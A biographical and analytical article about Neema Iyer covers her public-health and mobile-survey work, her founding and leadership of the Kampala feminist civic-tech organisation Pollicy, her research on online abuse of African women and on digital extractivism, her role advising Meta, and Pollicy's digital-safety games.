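# Neema Iyer: public health, the founding of Pollicy, and work in digital rights, art and games

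## From epidemiology to founding and leading Pollicy

Neema Iyer is a technologist and artist who founded Pollicy, a feminist civic technology organisation in Kampala, Uganda, and led it until August 2023. Pollicy studies how digital technology affects Africans, especially women. Before founding it, Iyer trained in public health and worked on mobile-phone projects in Africa, including a donor-funded project in Ugandan villages that she was coordinating in 2014. She has also criticised how such projects are run. In a 2020 interview with the Mozilla Foundation, she complained about consultants who "helicopter into African countries" and try out projects with little thought for consent or for what the projects achieve.

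Civic technology refers to digital tools and data work meant to improve how citizens and public institutions deal with each other, such as a text-message line for villagers to report a broken water pump. Data governance is the set of rules and practices that decide who may collect, hold, use and profit from data, from national privacy laws to how a charity handles its survey forms. Pollicy describes its approach as Afrofeminist, a term for feminist thought that starts from the lives and histories of African women.

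### Public health and mobile phones

Iyer was born in Lagos to Tanzanian and Indian parents and earned a Master of Public Health at Emory University in Atlanta. According to Gangji's 2021 Forbes Africa profile, *Driving Feminist Data For Change*, she concentrated on epidemiology and statistics. Much of epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads through populations, involves surveying many people and working out who did not respond. Her next employers ran similar surveys by phone.

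Bas Hoefman and Hajo van Beijma founded the first of them, Text to Change (later TTC Mobile), in 2007. A text-message survey needs very little equipment. An operator loads a list of phone numbers and a question into software, which sends the question to every number and stores each reply in a database with the sender's number and the time. Respondents can use the cheapest handset without an internet connection, but they must be able to read.

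VOTO Mobile, a Ghanaian company that later became Viamo, got around that with automated phone calls. In this system, called interactive voice response, people hear a recorded question in a local language and answer by pressing a key, which can also determine the next question. Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Mark Boots*, a profile of one of the company's founders, makes the case for the system on the grounds that the usual ways of consulting the world's poorest people are expensive and still leave out the most marginalised. Engineers Without Borders Canada noted that clinics could also use it to send health information to mothers. Neither method reaches people without phones, who in much of Africa are more often women.

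The best-documented part of Iyer's phone work is WASHtxt, a clean-water project in western Uganda. Text to Change ran it with Akvo, a maker of open-source software for collecting field data, and Grand Challenges Canada funded it. HumanIPO's *Text For Change launches WASHtxt sanitation project in Uganda* quoted Iyer, then Text to Change's programme coordinator in the country, on the plan. Workers with smartphones would map water sources using Akvo's Flow software. Text to Change's own platform, Vusion, would then connect the people who drew the water with hand-pump mechanics and the District Water Office, so that they could report breakdowns to someone who could fix them. About 70 per cent of sources were working at the time, and Iyer hoped to raise that to more than 95 per cent.

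In March 2014 the teams went to three districts to talk to water officers, chief administrative officers and the heads of the mechanics' associations, according to TechMoran's *SMS Technology Bringing Clean Water to Uganda's Remote Areas* (2014). Iyer said they would return within weeks to train the officials and mechanics on the software and encourage villagers to send texts. They planned to use text-message quizzes, skits, radio performances and print to make villagers aware of the reporting line.

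Grand Challenges Canada, the project's funder, counted 500 reports on pumps and water quality in the service's first two months. Kamwenge and Kyegegwa districts had about 2,500 water sources, so the reports covered at most one in five, and fewer if several people texted about the same pump. That is still a decent response to a new service. The funder also credited the project with faster repairs but didn't say how much faster, and its summary gives no end-of-project figure to compare with Iyer's 95 per cent. The reports are fair evidence that villagers would text the water office, but there is no evidence either way on whether more pumps ended up working.

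Iyer's time at Viamo is less well documented. Her press kit and Stanford PACS's profile *Neema Iyer* both mention large mobile and digital projects across Africa at the two companies, but give no job title or dates for Viamo. The experience clearly carried over to Pollicy, whose early Devex directory entry, *Pollicy*, lists years of work with text messages, recorded-voice systems and mobile network operators among its main selling points.

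### Starting Pollicy

Iyer has given two accounts of why she started Pollicy. In the better-known one, which Gangji reported in 2021, she had come back to Africa to work in a technology sector whose founders were mostly white men from the West, and decided it needed a fresh perspective that took gender into account. She said much of the technology came from Silicon Valley, and she did not feel that its designers had African women in mind as users. She argued that nobody could build platforms or policies that served those women without data on their needs.

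A year earlier, she had told the Mozilla Foundation that she was frustrated with the government services she had encountered while growing up and living across Africa, and that she wanted to work on solutions instead of just complaining. She did not mention women or foreign founders in that answer.

Both accounts can be true, but the 2020 version is closer to how Pollicy first presented itself. The Devex entry describes a "civic technology social enterprise" that offered consulting, data collection, crowdfunding technology and research to improve public services, and it does not mention gender. By the time Iyer spoke to Forbes Africa, the organisation had become openly feminist, and founders tend to explain an organisation's origins in terms of what it is now. In the later account, she probably chose to stress a different frustration rather than inventing one.

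Pollicy's name combines opinion polling and policymaking. "No one gets it," Iyer told Mozilla, and the press has tended to miss the wordplay. Gangji's profile and This Is Uganda's *Choose Your Own Fake News*, an article about one of its games, both call the organisation "Policy".

Sources disagree on whether Pollicy was founded in 2016 or 2017. Pollicy's history page gives 2016 for both its founding and its registration, and its anniversary zine of April 2026 gives the same year. But Iyer (2023), in her farewell post, *Reflecting on My Journey as Founder and Leader*, wrote that Pollicy began in Kampala in 2017. The organisation's annual report for 2024 supports her date, since Pollicy celebrated its seventh anniversary that year. Devex gives 2016 in its description and 2017 in the data field beside it. Iyer may have registered the organisation in 2016 and begun work in earnest in 2017, which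 would explain the discrepancy, but this is a guess. The date remains uncertain without an entry from Uganda's company register.

### Growth, and a change of subject

Pollicy's first independent projects dealt with open data, which anyone may reuse, and data literacy, the ability to read and use data. In 2018 it started two meet-up series for young and mid-career professionals, Data Club and Data Ladies, and moved from a co-working space into premises with room for a civic technology lab and events. The following year its staff tripled to more than 15, some working in Kampala and others remotely around the region. It also had a small fellowship programme for newcomers to the field.

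In 2019 Pollicy also held its first DataFest, a gathering in Kampala of several hundred academics, activists, bloggers and data scientists. Its theme was the use of data in government and business decisions. A second edition followed in April 2021, with a hackathon on air quality and more than 30 sessions, some online. By 2023 the focus had moved from helping institutions use data better to who gains and loses when they do, and the slogan was "No gender equality without data equality".

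The rest of the organisation changed in the same direction. In her farewell post, Iyer credits the feminist principles of the internet with reshaping how she and her colleagues thought. Activists first drafted these principles, which cover access, expression and consent online, in 2014. In mid-2020 Pollicy was finishing a five-country study of online abuse of women, and Iyer told Mozilla that she wanted to do more feminist research of that kind. In 2021 Pollicy began Future of Work, a digital safety programme mainly for women in the media, which now runs with local partners in seven countries.

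This was less of a break than it looks. In the same interview, Iyer cited figures from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, showing that the gender gap in mobile internet use in sub-Saharan Africa was 41 per cent in 2019, and that safety and security ranked third among the barriers that women without phones gave for not owning one. A government that moves its services onto phones will miss many of those women, however good its data. Someone who began with public services and asked who was not using them could easily end up working on online abuse. Pollicy also kept its older language for a while alongside the new. In its World Benchmarking Alliance directory entry, *POLLICY*, the organisation says it believes that data can revolutionise government services and, in the next sentence, that it is important to criticise these technologies from a feminist standpoint.

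Some projects belonged to both periods. In four districts of northern Uganda's Acholi region, Pollicy asked people with disabilities how they used phones, computers and assistive devices, then worked with local companies to publicise low-cost devices already on sale nearby. The resulting report was the organisation's first to be printed in braille. When Iyer left Pollicy, she named this project among her favourites, along with a set of murals about public services in Kampala.

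Grants paid for most of this. Pollicy lists among its funders and partners Facebook, Mozilla, the Omidyar Network, the Dutch development organisation Hivos and GIZ, the German government's development agency. Gangji said the money came mostly from "big tech", a label that fits Facebook but is awkward for Mozilla. An organisation that criticises platforms should explain why it takes their money.

By its own count, Pollicy has worked on more than 100 projects, held over 200 data events and trained close to 5,000 people. These figures measure activity and don't cover what the 5,000 people did with the training. The project figure also seems to be more a round number than a running tally, since "more than 100" appears both on a history page whose last dated event is from 2021 and in the zine of 2026. The history page also has an item headed "Forbes 30 under 30", which can mislead because the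 text underneath describes only a feature in Forbes Africa, and Gangji's profile gives Iyer's age as 34.

### Leading from abroad

Iyer left Uganda in early 2019, the year Pollicy's staff tripled. She led the organisation from abroad for the rest of her tenure, about four and a half years, which was longer than she had led it from Kampala. When other organisations switched to remote work during the pandemic in 2020, she was already in Germany and her team was used to working that way.

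In her farewell post she called this an experiment, inspired mainly by The Engine Room, a non-profit that advises activists on technology. Pollicy kept its Kampala office open. Colleagues in Uganda split their time between office and home, and everybody else worked remotely. She concluded that a remote organisation is entirely possible if people build it with "care, trust and intentionality". That advice is hard to apply, but Pollicy's practices are more informative. Since 2021 it has slowed its operations for a week each year so that staff can rest. In 2024, by then under new leadership, it brought the whole team to Nairobi for a retreat before that week, partly so that new recruits could meet their colleagues.

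"I hate looking for funding," Iyer told Mozilla in 2020, adding that many traditional donors had application and reporting systems that killed creativity before it could start. Three years later she made much the same complaint more diplomatically. She wrote that many donors had been open to new ideas, but that many still worked through established systems that newcomers found hard to enter, and that feminist technology was a niche, "emerging thematic area". In July 2023, in the last weeks of her tenure, Pollicy held a round table with funders to find out their priorities and argue for more money for such work. Pollicy continued this effort after her tenure, presenting eight principles of feminist technology funding to 50 grantmakers, activists and technologists at a 2024 forum in Bangkok.

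Iyer also wrote that she had tried to lead with kindness and had "very likely failed many times". The post is generous with its thanks, and it is a departing director's view of her own leadership, which her former staff might or might not share.

Irene Mwendwa took over as executive director on 1 August 2023. She is a lawyer by background who has worked on elections, technology and digital inclusion, according to her Open Government Partnership profile. Iyer said she was confident in the choice because Mwendwa knew the funders, had a wide network, and understood Kenya, where Iyer saw room for Pollicy to grow. Pollicy did expand there. Its 2024 annual report lists a Nairobi address alongside the Kampala one, and it held that year's DataFest in Nairobi with Aga Khan University, drawing close to 1,000 people in person and online. It also appointed directors of finance and communications, roles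 that founders often fill themselves in the early years.

### Pollicy since the handover

Under Mwendwa, Pollicy has kept its feminist stance and taken on more work about labour and political office. In 2024 it introduced ROSA, a platform for women in politics who face online abuse, which offers resources, passes reports on to social media companies and provides emergency money. Mwendwa promised that in 2025 Pollicy would work more closely with people who earn their living on digital platforms, through a manifesto called Fair Digital Kazi (*kazi* is Swahili for work). In its annual report for 2024, Pollicy acknowledged difficult finances and changing donor priorities.

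DataFest Africa returned to Kampala on 30 and 31 October 2025. Part of the discussion was about the Africans who label data for artificial intelligence systems, including Kenyan workers on precarious contracts (Ainembabazi, 2025, *Advancing African-Centred AI is a Priority for Development in Africa*). Visitors could also walk through the Afrofeminist Data Museum, an exhibition Pollicy had launched the year before.

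Much of the work in 2026 is more modest. After Uganda's local council elections in February, Pollicy and a partner organisation, Vuka Her, trained newly elected women from Wakiso District and two smaller councils. Pollicy (2026) described sessions in Luganda, the participants' own language, on using strong passwords and two-factor authentication, spotting false stories, and running a WhatsApp group. Most of the women already owned phones. The obstacles were fear of making a mistake in public, worry about privacy, and a sense that social media was for entertainment. The trainer concluded that a single teaching style does not keep everyone engaged, and that much of the learning happened when the women explained things to one another. The account is small and well observed, though Pollicy was writing about its own training and did not report what the councillors did afterwards.

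In August the conference moved to Zanzibar and was renamed Data Tamasha Africa, after the Swahili word for festival. Pollicy hosted it with Tanzania Data Lab, in collaboration with Zanzibar's communications ministry, and The Citizen's *Zanzibar hosts three-day Data Tamasha Africa 2026* (2026) reported more than 300 delegates from 30 countries. Pollicy's *Terms of Reference for Data Tamasha Africa 2026 Curators* (2026), issued that spring to recruit session curators, promised a "products-first" event built around working data tools and civic technologies by Africans, which participants would test against regulation and feminist standards of accountability. The programme partly recalls Pollicy's early work, with public services and usable tools again near the top.

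Iyer appears to remain an adviser to Pollicy, but her seat on the board may have lapsed, so it is uncertain whether she still has a formal say in any of this. In August 2023 she wrote that she would stay on as an adviser and remain on the board. During the period that the 2024 report covers, the board discussed how to move to a new membership, but the report does not list the members' names. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Parliamentary Track* lists her as "Founder and Advisor" and does not mention a board seat. It is hardly independent evidence, though, because its text matches the short biography in her press kit almost word for word.

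## Research, fellowships and advisory roles

Iyer published her main research between August 2020 and June 2021, while running Pollicy from abroad. Some of it is based on a large survey, some on interviews and some on other people's published work. Her most striking claims are not always based on the strongest evidence.

### Measuring online abuse

The five-country study that Iyer was finishing when she spoke to Mozilla came out in August 2020. It examined online gender-based violence, meaning harassment, threats, stalking or exposure on the internet aimed at people because of their gender. Little African data existed on the subject. Uganda's 2016 household survey, for instance, had a figure for domestic violence but none for online abuse.

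Iyer, Nyamwire and Nabulega (2020), in *Alternate Realities, Alternate Internets*, reported on face-to-face interviews with 3,306 women in Addis Ababa, Nairobi, Kampala, Dakar and Johannesburg. The women were aged 18 to 65 and used the internet at least once a week. The team also ran five focus groups of ten women and held longer interviews with women who had experienced abuse. (The methods section counts five of these longer interviews, but the text quotes at least eleven interviewees, so it probably means five per country.)

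Of the women surveyed, 28.2 per cent had experienced some form of online violence, most often sexual harassment, offensive name-calling or stalking. Two-thirds of those affected blocked the person responsible, 14.5 per cent deleted or deactivated an account, and 12.2 per cent stopped using a service. Only 12.4 per cent reported the abuse to the platform. In Uganda, 95 per cent of respondents knew of no law that protected them, although the country had criminalised cyber harassment and cyberstalking in 2011.

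Iyer and colleagues state that these figures are not national estimates. They used a convenience sample, which means that interviewers spoke to women who were easy to reach instead of choosing them at random. Victims might have been more willing than other women to talk to an interviewer, or less willing. The results don't show which, and a larger sample wouldn't correct any resulting bias.

One of the study's main arguments is that abuse drives women offline. The survey may understate this effect, because the rule about weekly internet use excluded women who had left the internet altogether. The survey also included no men, so it cannot show whether women suffer more online abuse than men do.

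The percentages for smaller groups need even more caution. If 12.4 per cent of the affected women reported the abuse to a platform, that is only about 115 women across all five countries, so the finding that 57 per cent of such reports in Uganda went unresolved probably rests on a few dozen cases at most.

Facebook accounted for 71.2 per cent of incidents. It may have handled abuse badly, or more of the women may have used it, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations without figures on how much they used each platform. One Ethiopian focus group participant thought Telegram was worse, because Facebook at least had a system for removing intimate images.

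Global Voices' *Toward a cyberfeminist future* (2020) called the study the first of its kind and reported Iyer's explanation that it was meant to inform policy. It is good enough for that purpose because it shows that abuse is common among women online in the country's largest city and that few of them know where to complain, even though it doesn't give a precise national rate.

Pollicy used a different method for Uganda's elections of January 2021, monitoring the Facebook and Twitter accounts of 152 candidates and 50 other prominent people during the campaign. The National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy, supported the work. At least half of the women experienced online violence, according to Pollicy's annual report for 2021, *Rising to the Challenge* (2022). Monitoring catches abuse that a respondent might forget or prefer not to discuss. However,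 it misses private messages, and the experiences of politicians during an election campaign are a poor guide to those of other women.

### Asking feminist organisers about data

The next large study dealt with data that feminist groups needed but couldn't get. For *Afrofeminist Data Futures* (2021), Iyer, Chair and Achieng mapped more than 120 feminist organisations in sub-Saharan Africa, then held 20 interviews and four focus groups in English, French and Portuguese. They count 20 countries, while Pollicy's annual report gives 50 women from 25 countries. The focus groups may explain why the report counts more women than there were interviews, but not why it counts more countries.

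The interviews are most useful where they explain why data is missing. One participant pointed out that telecoms companies ask customers their gender when they register a SIM card, then tell researchers they have no figures by gender. An Angolan interviewee said that searches for almost any subject brought up Brazilian websites. Others had collected their own data but had nobody who could analyse it.

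Some groups wanted to be counted, including a trans movement whose representative saw data as necessary for being accepted by society. But being counted also makes people easier to find, which is dangerous where the state or their families are hostile. Iyer and colleagues borrow the phrase "paradox of exposure" for this. They propose a form of data governance in which African women control information about themselves, and stories and case studies count as evidence alongside statistics.

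Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of these problems is. The researchers found organisations partly through their own networks and acknowledged the gaps in their map. The study appears to be the one that won Pollicy the research prize at the 2021 EQUALS in Tech awards. In the same year, Quartz listed Iyer among its Africa Innovators, and she was recognised at the first Digital Equality Awards.

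### Digital extractivism

Iyer was a practitioner fellow at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab in 2021–22. Her work most closely tied to the fellowship is *Automated Imperialism, Expansionist Dreams* (2021), a paper she wrote with Garnett Achieng, Favour Borokini and Uri Ludger, with support from Stanford and the Omidyar Network. The four co-authors reviewed academic work, opinion pieces and blog posts, and interviewed experts. They used the term digital extractivism for taking wealth, labour, data or minerals from Africa through digital business, in patterns they trace to colonial rule. They identified nine forms but did not consider the list complete.

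| Form | How it works | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| Digital labour | Companies hire where pay is lower or labour law weaker | Outsourcing in South Africa |
| Illicit financial flows | Companies avoid tax in the countries where they make their sales | Uber's Dutch shell companies |
| Data extraction | Companies collect and profit from personal data where privacy law is weak | Facebook's Free Basics, a free but limited internet service |
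| Natural resource mining | Countries export raw minerals and import finished goods | Coltan from the Democratic Republic of Congo |
| Infrastructure monopolies | Foreign companies build the networks and gain control over them | Huawei and ZTE |
| Digital lending | Loan apps charge very high interest and contact borrowers' friends to shame them | Opera's loan apps in Kenya |
| Funding structures | Foreign investors favour founders who seem familiar | Jumia, an online retailer |
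| Beta testing | Companies and aid agencies try new systems on people who can't easily refuse | Biometric registration of refugees |
| Platform governance | Distant companies set the rules for speech and moderate African languages poorly | Unrest in Ethiopia in 2020 |

A review like this can bring cases together and suggest what they have in common, but it can't show how typical they are, because the cases were chosen as examples of extraction. The category is also very wide. It includes loan apps, but also coltan mining and tax avoidance, which would both exist without digital business, and it isn't obvious that one policy could deal with all three.

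Digital labour includes labelling data used to train artificial intelligence systems. A company that needs images labelled or posts checked can find workers through an online marketplace such as Upwork or an outsourcing firm such as Sama. It chooses a country with low wages or weak labour law, a practice known as labour arbitrage. Africa has become more attractive to such companies as pay has risen in India and the Philippines.

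Workers who ask for more money fear that the client will go to somebody cheaper. Many also don't know what product they are helping to build, so they can't judge what their work is worth to the buyer. Iyer and colleagues cite pay of $9 a day for data labelling at Sama in 2018. They also note that Facebook paid at least $1,000 each to content moderators in the United States who developed mental health problems on the job, but did not make the offer to moderators elsewhere.

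Their detailed case comes from South Africa's call centres and other outsourced business services, an industry related to data labelling. In 2020 the country overtook India as British companies' preferred place for such work. Companies could hire English-speaking staff there for 40 to 50 per cent less than at home. Mohammad Amir Anwar and Mark Graham, whose fieldwork supplies most of the evidence, found close monitoring, stress, insecure contracts and few chances of promotion. This is decent evidence about call centres, but there is less evidence about data labelling itself.

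A government that insists on permanent contracts and higher pay may lose the jobs to another country, and several governments have loosened their labour laws to attract employers. A union in a single country faces the same risk, so Iyer and her co-authors put their hopes in trade unions that organise across borders. They do not explain how workers on short contracts, who may never meet, would build such a union.

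Iyer has also served as principal investigator in Uganda for Fairwork, a research project directed by Graham that tries to improve platform work through public ratings. Fairwork scores each company out of ten, with up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. It awards a point only when there is evidence that the company meets the standard, so a low score can mean either that working conditions are bad or that there isn't enough evidence that they are good.

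### How far the colonial comparison goes

In Kannan's Stanford HAI interview, *Digital Extractivism in Africa Mirrors Colonial Practices* (2022), Iyer compared the growing importance of data to the value of South African diamonds in the 1860s. Colonial economies sent raw materials to distant markets and left little processing or manufacturing behind. The comparison works well for questions about who profits and who sets the terms. A labeller in Nairobi whose work improves a product owned in California has no share in the product and no say in how the owner uses it.

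The comparison with colonialism works less well as an account of what happens to the people involved. Iyer and her co-authors concede that digital work brings jobs to places with high unemployment, and that the workers earn more than their counterparts in traditional jobs. Colonial mines and plantations relied on violence and forced labour. Someone who takes the best of several poor offers is in a weak position, but not the same one as a forced labourer, and closing the employer down would probably make it worse. The stronger complaint is about how the parties divide the gains, which can be valid even if the worker is no worse off than before.

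Colonial railways ran from mines and plantations to the ports and did little to connect African communities with one another. A mobile network carries data abroad, but it also lets two people in Kampala talk to each other. Huawei has built about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks, by the paper's figures, and Chinese money filled funding gaps that Western donors had been reluctant to fill. Dependence on China carries real dangers, including surveillance, but the networks are useful to Africans in a way that colonial railways often weren't.

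Data also differs from diamonds because copying it does not use it up. Africans lose control of the data, and often access to it, since a company can treat it as a trade secret and keep it from local businesses and governments. Law seems to matter a great deal. When WhatsApp changed its privacy terms in 2021, users in the European Union could opt out of the data sharing, while users in Africa and India at first had to accept it or leave. Colonial history may help explain why African regulators are weak, but stronger regulators would help whatever the explanation. Most of the paper's recommendations, such as consumer rights, unions and regional agreements, would make sense even to a reader who rejected the comparison.

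Iyer and her co-authors write in the paper that a white founder is 47,000 per cent more likely to get funding in Kenya than in the United States. Iyer repeated the figure to Kannan as one of the main findings, but it should not be used at all. The paper's source is The Guardian's *Silicon Valley Has Deep Pockets for African Startups*, which credited the calculation to the entrepreneur Roble Musse. TechCabal traced his finding to a blog post.

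According to Quartz, Musse's figures were that white founders led 70 per cent of funded startups and that expatriates made up 0.15 per cent of the population. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 467, which is apparently the source of the 47,000 per cent. This calculation counts every resident of Kenya, including children, as a potential founder. Measuring bias would require comparing founders who asked investors for money.

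*Startups in Africa* (Colonnelli, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for Iyer's point that foreign investors hold great power over which African companies grow. The study matched records of venture capital deals to founders' education and work histories. About 80 per cent of deals involved a foreign investor, and more than 60 per cent of funded founders had studied or worked outside Africa. However, the study measured foreign connections, not race, so an African founder with a foreign degree would be in the favoured group.

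### Artificial intelligence and the Mozilla fellowship

In 2022 Iyer was also a senior fellow in "trustworthy AI" at Mozilla. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellow, Trustworthy AI*, her project was on the prevalence of online violence against women in Africa. The 2020 survey covered a very similar subject. It is unclear which of her publications, if any, came out of the fellowship.

Iyer told Kannan that AI companies advertise what their systems can do while hiding the cheap labour that makes them work, and that they collect Africans' data without returning an equivalent share of the profit. She also worried about African cities that help foreign companies improve surveillance tools by giving them biometric data. She wanted developers to assess risks and consult the public before releasing a system, and the African Union to strengthen its convention on cybersecurity and data protection.

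The Goethe-Institut's *What does the future of feminist AI look like?* argues that African women's groups should debate AI early and help shape the rules, instead of reacting once the systems are in place. Iyer criticises the industry but does not oppose the technology. She complained to Kannan about the amount of pessimism in the field and wanted to "make space for joy". The interview was in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, so her examples are moderation, data labelling and surveillance rather than chatbots.

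### Advising Meta

In mid-2021, Facebook (now Meta) appointed Iyer to a new group of advisers on women's safety. Southworth (2021), Facebook's head of women's safety, introduced the 12 activists, academics and charity leaders in *Partnering With Experts to Promote Women's Safety* and said they would help the company develop policies, products and programmes. People often call the group a board, which makes it sound more powerful than it is. Southworth promised quarterly meetings but did not mention a vote, a veto or any duty to publish the group's advice.

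In Balungi's Daily Monitor profile, *Neema Iyer: Blazing a trail in technology and data* (2021), Iyer said she wanted "more representation on these kinds of boards" so that companies would hear about problems they might otherwise miss. She said two-thirds of Ugandans were not online, and asked what should happen if somebody posted a picture of a woman who doesn't use the internet and strangers started commenting on it. The woman may never see the post, and a reporting button is little use to her, a problem that an engineer in California could easily overlook. (The profile gives the 2020 survey the wrong title, "Alternate Realities, Alternate Identities".)

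Iyer is probably still one of Meta's women's safety advisers, at least formally. Meta's page *Women's safety* lists both Iyer and Irene Mwendwa, her successor at Pollicy, as current advisers. Meta's *Women's Safety Partners* also gives a list it describes as current, but it differs from the first and includes only Iyer from Pollicy. Both pages were online in 2026, so at least one must be out of date. Neither shows whether she attends the meetings.

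Meta took Iyer's advice and also funded Pollicy's research. Pollicy names the company as the funder of *Afrofeminist Data Futures*, which appeared a few months before her appointment. The worry about such an arrangement is that an organisation will soften its criticism of a company whose money it needs, and that the company can point to its feminist advisers when others criticise it.

Iyer's published work gives little sign that she held back criticism of Facebook. The 2020 survey criticised Facebook and Twitter for neglecting African markets and employing hardly any staff there. The Meta-funded study discussed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political firm misused the data of millions of Facebook users, and quoted a participant who saw technology companies as part of the oppression of black and brown women. *Automated Imperialism* called Facebook and other large companies "particularly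 complicit" in extracting data. In August 2022, a year after joining the advisers, Iyer told Kannan that Meta's content moderators in Kenya were underpaid and "inhumanely treated".

Money can also influence which questions a researcher asks, which is harder to rule out. Pollicy's page for the Meta-funded project, *Afro Feminist Data Futures*, says one aim is to advise technology companies on how to share non-commercial datasets. That is a useful question for feminist groups, but also a comfortable one for Facebook, which was already promoting its free datasets. The harsher paper on extractivism had other funders. This doesn't prove that Meta influenced the research, since Pollicy may have sought funding for a project it already wanted to do.

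Iyer does not appear to have explained publicly why Pollicy accepted Meta's money. In the study that Meta paid for, she and her co-authors warned that feminist movements that depend on grants can end up serving their donors' agendas and drift from their original purpose. They were writing mainly about charities and development agencies, but the argument applies equally to a technology company.

The benefits of advising from inside are equally hard to measure. Southworth credited the advisers with helping to develop an online safety hub for women, which Facebook planned to offer in 55 languages. Iyer had called for safety advice in local languages in her research, so the hub fits what she wanted, but a company of Facebook's size could have built it without her. A clearer test would be whether Facebook now resolves more of the complaints that African women send it. In the 2020 survey, a third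 of the Kenyan women who reported abuse to a platform got a reply but no action.

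## Illustration, games and doctoral research

In 2020 Iyer told the Mozilla Foundation that she was always looking for ways to discuss digital rights with people who "don't have time to read technical articles", and that she wanted to bring her love of drawing to the subject. She was fitting art around running an organisation at the time, and said that her happiest days were those when she could draw for hours, but that they were very rare. By 2025 she was designing a game as part of her doctoral research.

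### Illustration and data murals

Iyer illustrated many of Pollicy's reports. She says on her website that her illustrations and paintings explore feminism and futurism through bold colours, tropical motifs and women protagonists. She has also described her art for Pollicy as Afrofuturist, a term for work that imagines futures, often with advanced technology, centred on African people and cultures.

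Iyer drew the characters for Pollicy's game *Choose Your Own Fake News*, including Aida, a retired grandmother of 62, which is an unusual age for a game heroine. She also worked on the art for the later *Digital SafeTea* (2021), though probably not alone, since the screenshots in Koigi's *Digital SafeTea* (2022), an interview with a Pollicy researcher, carry the names of Laurentiu Dimitru and Alex Averas. Goitse, a student who faces harassment in that game, doesn't look like a victim. She wears a fuchsia blazer and high-cut trousers, with a flower behind one ear, according to Quartz's *An online game is helping Ugandan women to combat online violence*.

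Create Your Kampala, a project about public services in Uganda's capital, used art as part of its research. Pollicy first asked residents across the city what they thought of the services. Residents and artists, with Iyer among the painters, then made data murals, public wall paintings that show findings from data gathered with the people who live nearby. Pollicy also brought residents together with local government to discuss how to improve the services.

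People who answer an ordinary survey rarely see the results. A mural stays in the neighbourhood, where people who can't read or don't have a phone can see the findings and disagree with them. But a mural has room for only a few findings, and these were about residents' opinions of services, which can differ from how well the services work. An official could also dismiss a mural by questioning how many people held the opinion it showed.

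Iyer ends her description of the project with the discussions and doesn't say whether any service improved afterwards. It is also unclear whether any service improved after WASHtxt, her 2014 clean-water project.

Pollicy also made *Price is Wrong*, a mockumentary about digital safety in Uganda with a full cast of actors. Iyer later dated it to 2021, but in mid-2020 she told Mozilla that Pollicy had just made a three-part mockumentary on digital security with support from the University of California, Berkeley. The two may be the same work. In TechCabal's *Digital SafeTea is helping young African women stay safe online* (2021), she listed dance, poetry and chatbots among Pollicy's other experiments.

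### Choose Your Own Fake News

Pollicy released *Choose Your Own Fake News* in June 2020 with a Creative Media Award from Mozilla, which was then funding art about the effects of artificial intelligence on media and truth. The game is interactive fiction, a text-led form in which the player's choices decide the story. Unlike a mural or a film, it continues only when the player acts. The writer links each choice to the scene that follows from it, so two players who start in the same place can end up with different stories.

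The player takes the part of Aida; Flora, a student looking for work; or Jo, a shopkeeper. All three live in East Africa and come across headlines, videos and social media posts about jobs, vaccines and elections. The player decides what to believe and what to pass on. Global Voices' *A new game plays with ideas about how disinformation works* (2020) described a choice in which Aida has to decide whether to share a WhatsApp video, forwarded by her cousin, of a child crying after a measles vaccination. According to the Mozilla Foundation, players who choose badly can fall for a fraud, put a loved one in hospital or accidentally incite a mob.

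The measles video is a good test because it could be genuine, as children do cry after injections. Checking whether someone has doctored the footage won't stop a player from wrongly concluding that the vaccine harmed the child. The video also comes from a relative, whom Aida has more reason to trust than a stranger.

Players see the result of forwarding a rumour within minutes, whereas in life people rarely find out what happened next. This makes the lesson clear, but it could also lead players to overestimate how often one message leads to violence. Iyer's stated aim was fairly modest. *Ugandan App Shows Dangers of Fake News* reports that she told CNN she wanted people to think about how their choices can help spread inaccurate information.

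Iyer addressed parts of the problem beyond individual choices in *Terms and Conditions*, a podcast on digital rights in Africa she hosted with Berhan Taye. In the episode they released alongside the game, they discussed trolls, bots and the lynchings in India that followed WhatsApp rumours about child kidnappings. Iyer also argued that automated moderation misses the nuances of language and culture.

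Global Voices reported Iyer's estimate that bots designed to shape opinion account for up to half of all online activity. That figure is too high, because estimates of that size normally count all automated traffic, including the programs that index web pages for search engines, and much of that traffic has nothing to do with opinion.

### Digital SafeTea

A year later Pollicy used the same format to teach women about online safety. It made *Digital SafeTea* with Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights organisation with offices in several African countries, and built on Paradigm Initiative's safety toolkit, Ayeta. Safety training mostly went to journalists and human rights defenders, often by invitation only. Yet TechCabal noted that 29.2 per cent of the women in Pollicy's five-country survey did not know where to find information on online safety.

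Besides Goitse, players can choose Dami, a Nigerian business owner, or Aisha, who runs an organisation that supports women and comes under attack for speaking out. The threats include phishing, impersonation, doxing (publishing someone's private details) and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Players continue the story by choosing a response to each threat, and get advice and links to further guides along the way.

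In one scene, Goitse hears about a rape case in South Africa that is trending on Twitter. She likes and retweets a post about it, adding that she lives in fear that domestic violence will kill her. Another user sends her an insult in a private message, and she has to decide what to do next. After the harassment, according to the news site Thred, the player goes through a step-by-step guide to privacy.

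The main advantage of this format over a leaflet is probably that it gives people advice when they want it, which makes it easier to absorb. The scene also shows a limit of safety training in general. Stricter privacy settings can keep strangers out of Goitse's messages, but they may also make it harder for her to be heard on a subject she cares about, while whoever insulted her faces no consequences.

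Pollicy had trouble translating the game. Garnett Achieng, the researcher Koigi interviewed, said translators were hard to find and that digital security was difficult to explain in the same depth in local languages. Branching stories add to the work because a translator has to cover every scene, including those that any one player will miss. By March 2022 the game was available in English, Luganda, Swahili and French, but a planned version in Nigerian Pidgin was not ready. Achieng also wanted new storylines about rural women and refugees, since the existing ones were about urban women.

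In April 2022 the game was one of ten winners of an innovation award from UNESCO and Netexplo, according to Zuba Network's *Uganda's 'Digital SafeTea' Game Wins UNESCO-Netexplo Global Award* (2022). There is little evidence that it works. Achieng told Koigi that people enjoyed it and that trainers had used it with college students "with great impact", but she gave no figures. Pollicy's page about the game, *Digital Safetea*, doesn't give the number of players or any measure of what they learned, and neither do the Mozilla and Global Voices articles about *Choose Your Own Fake News*.

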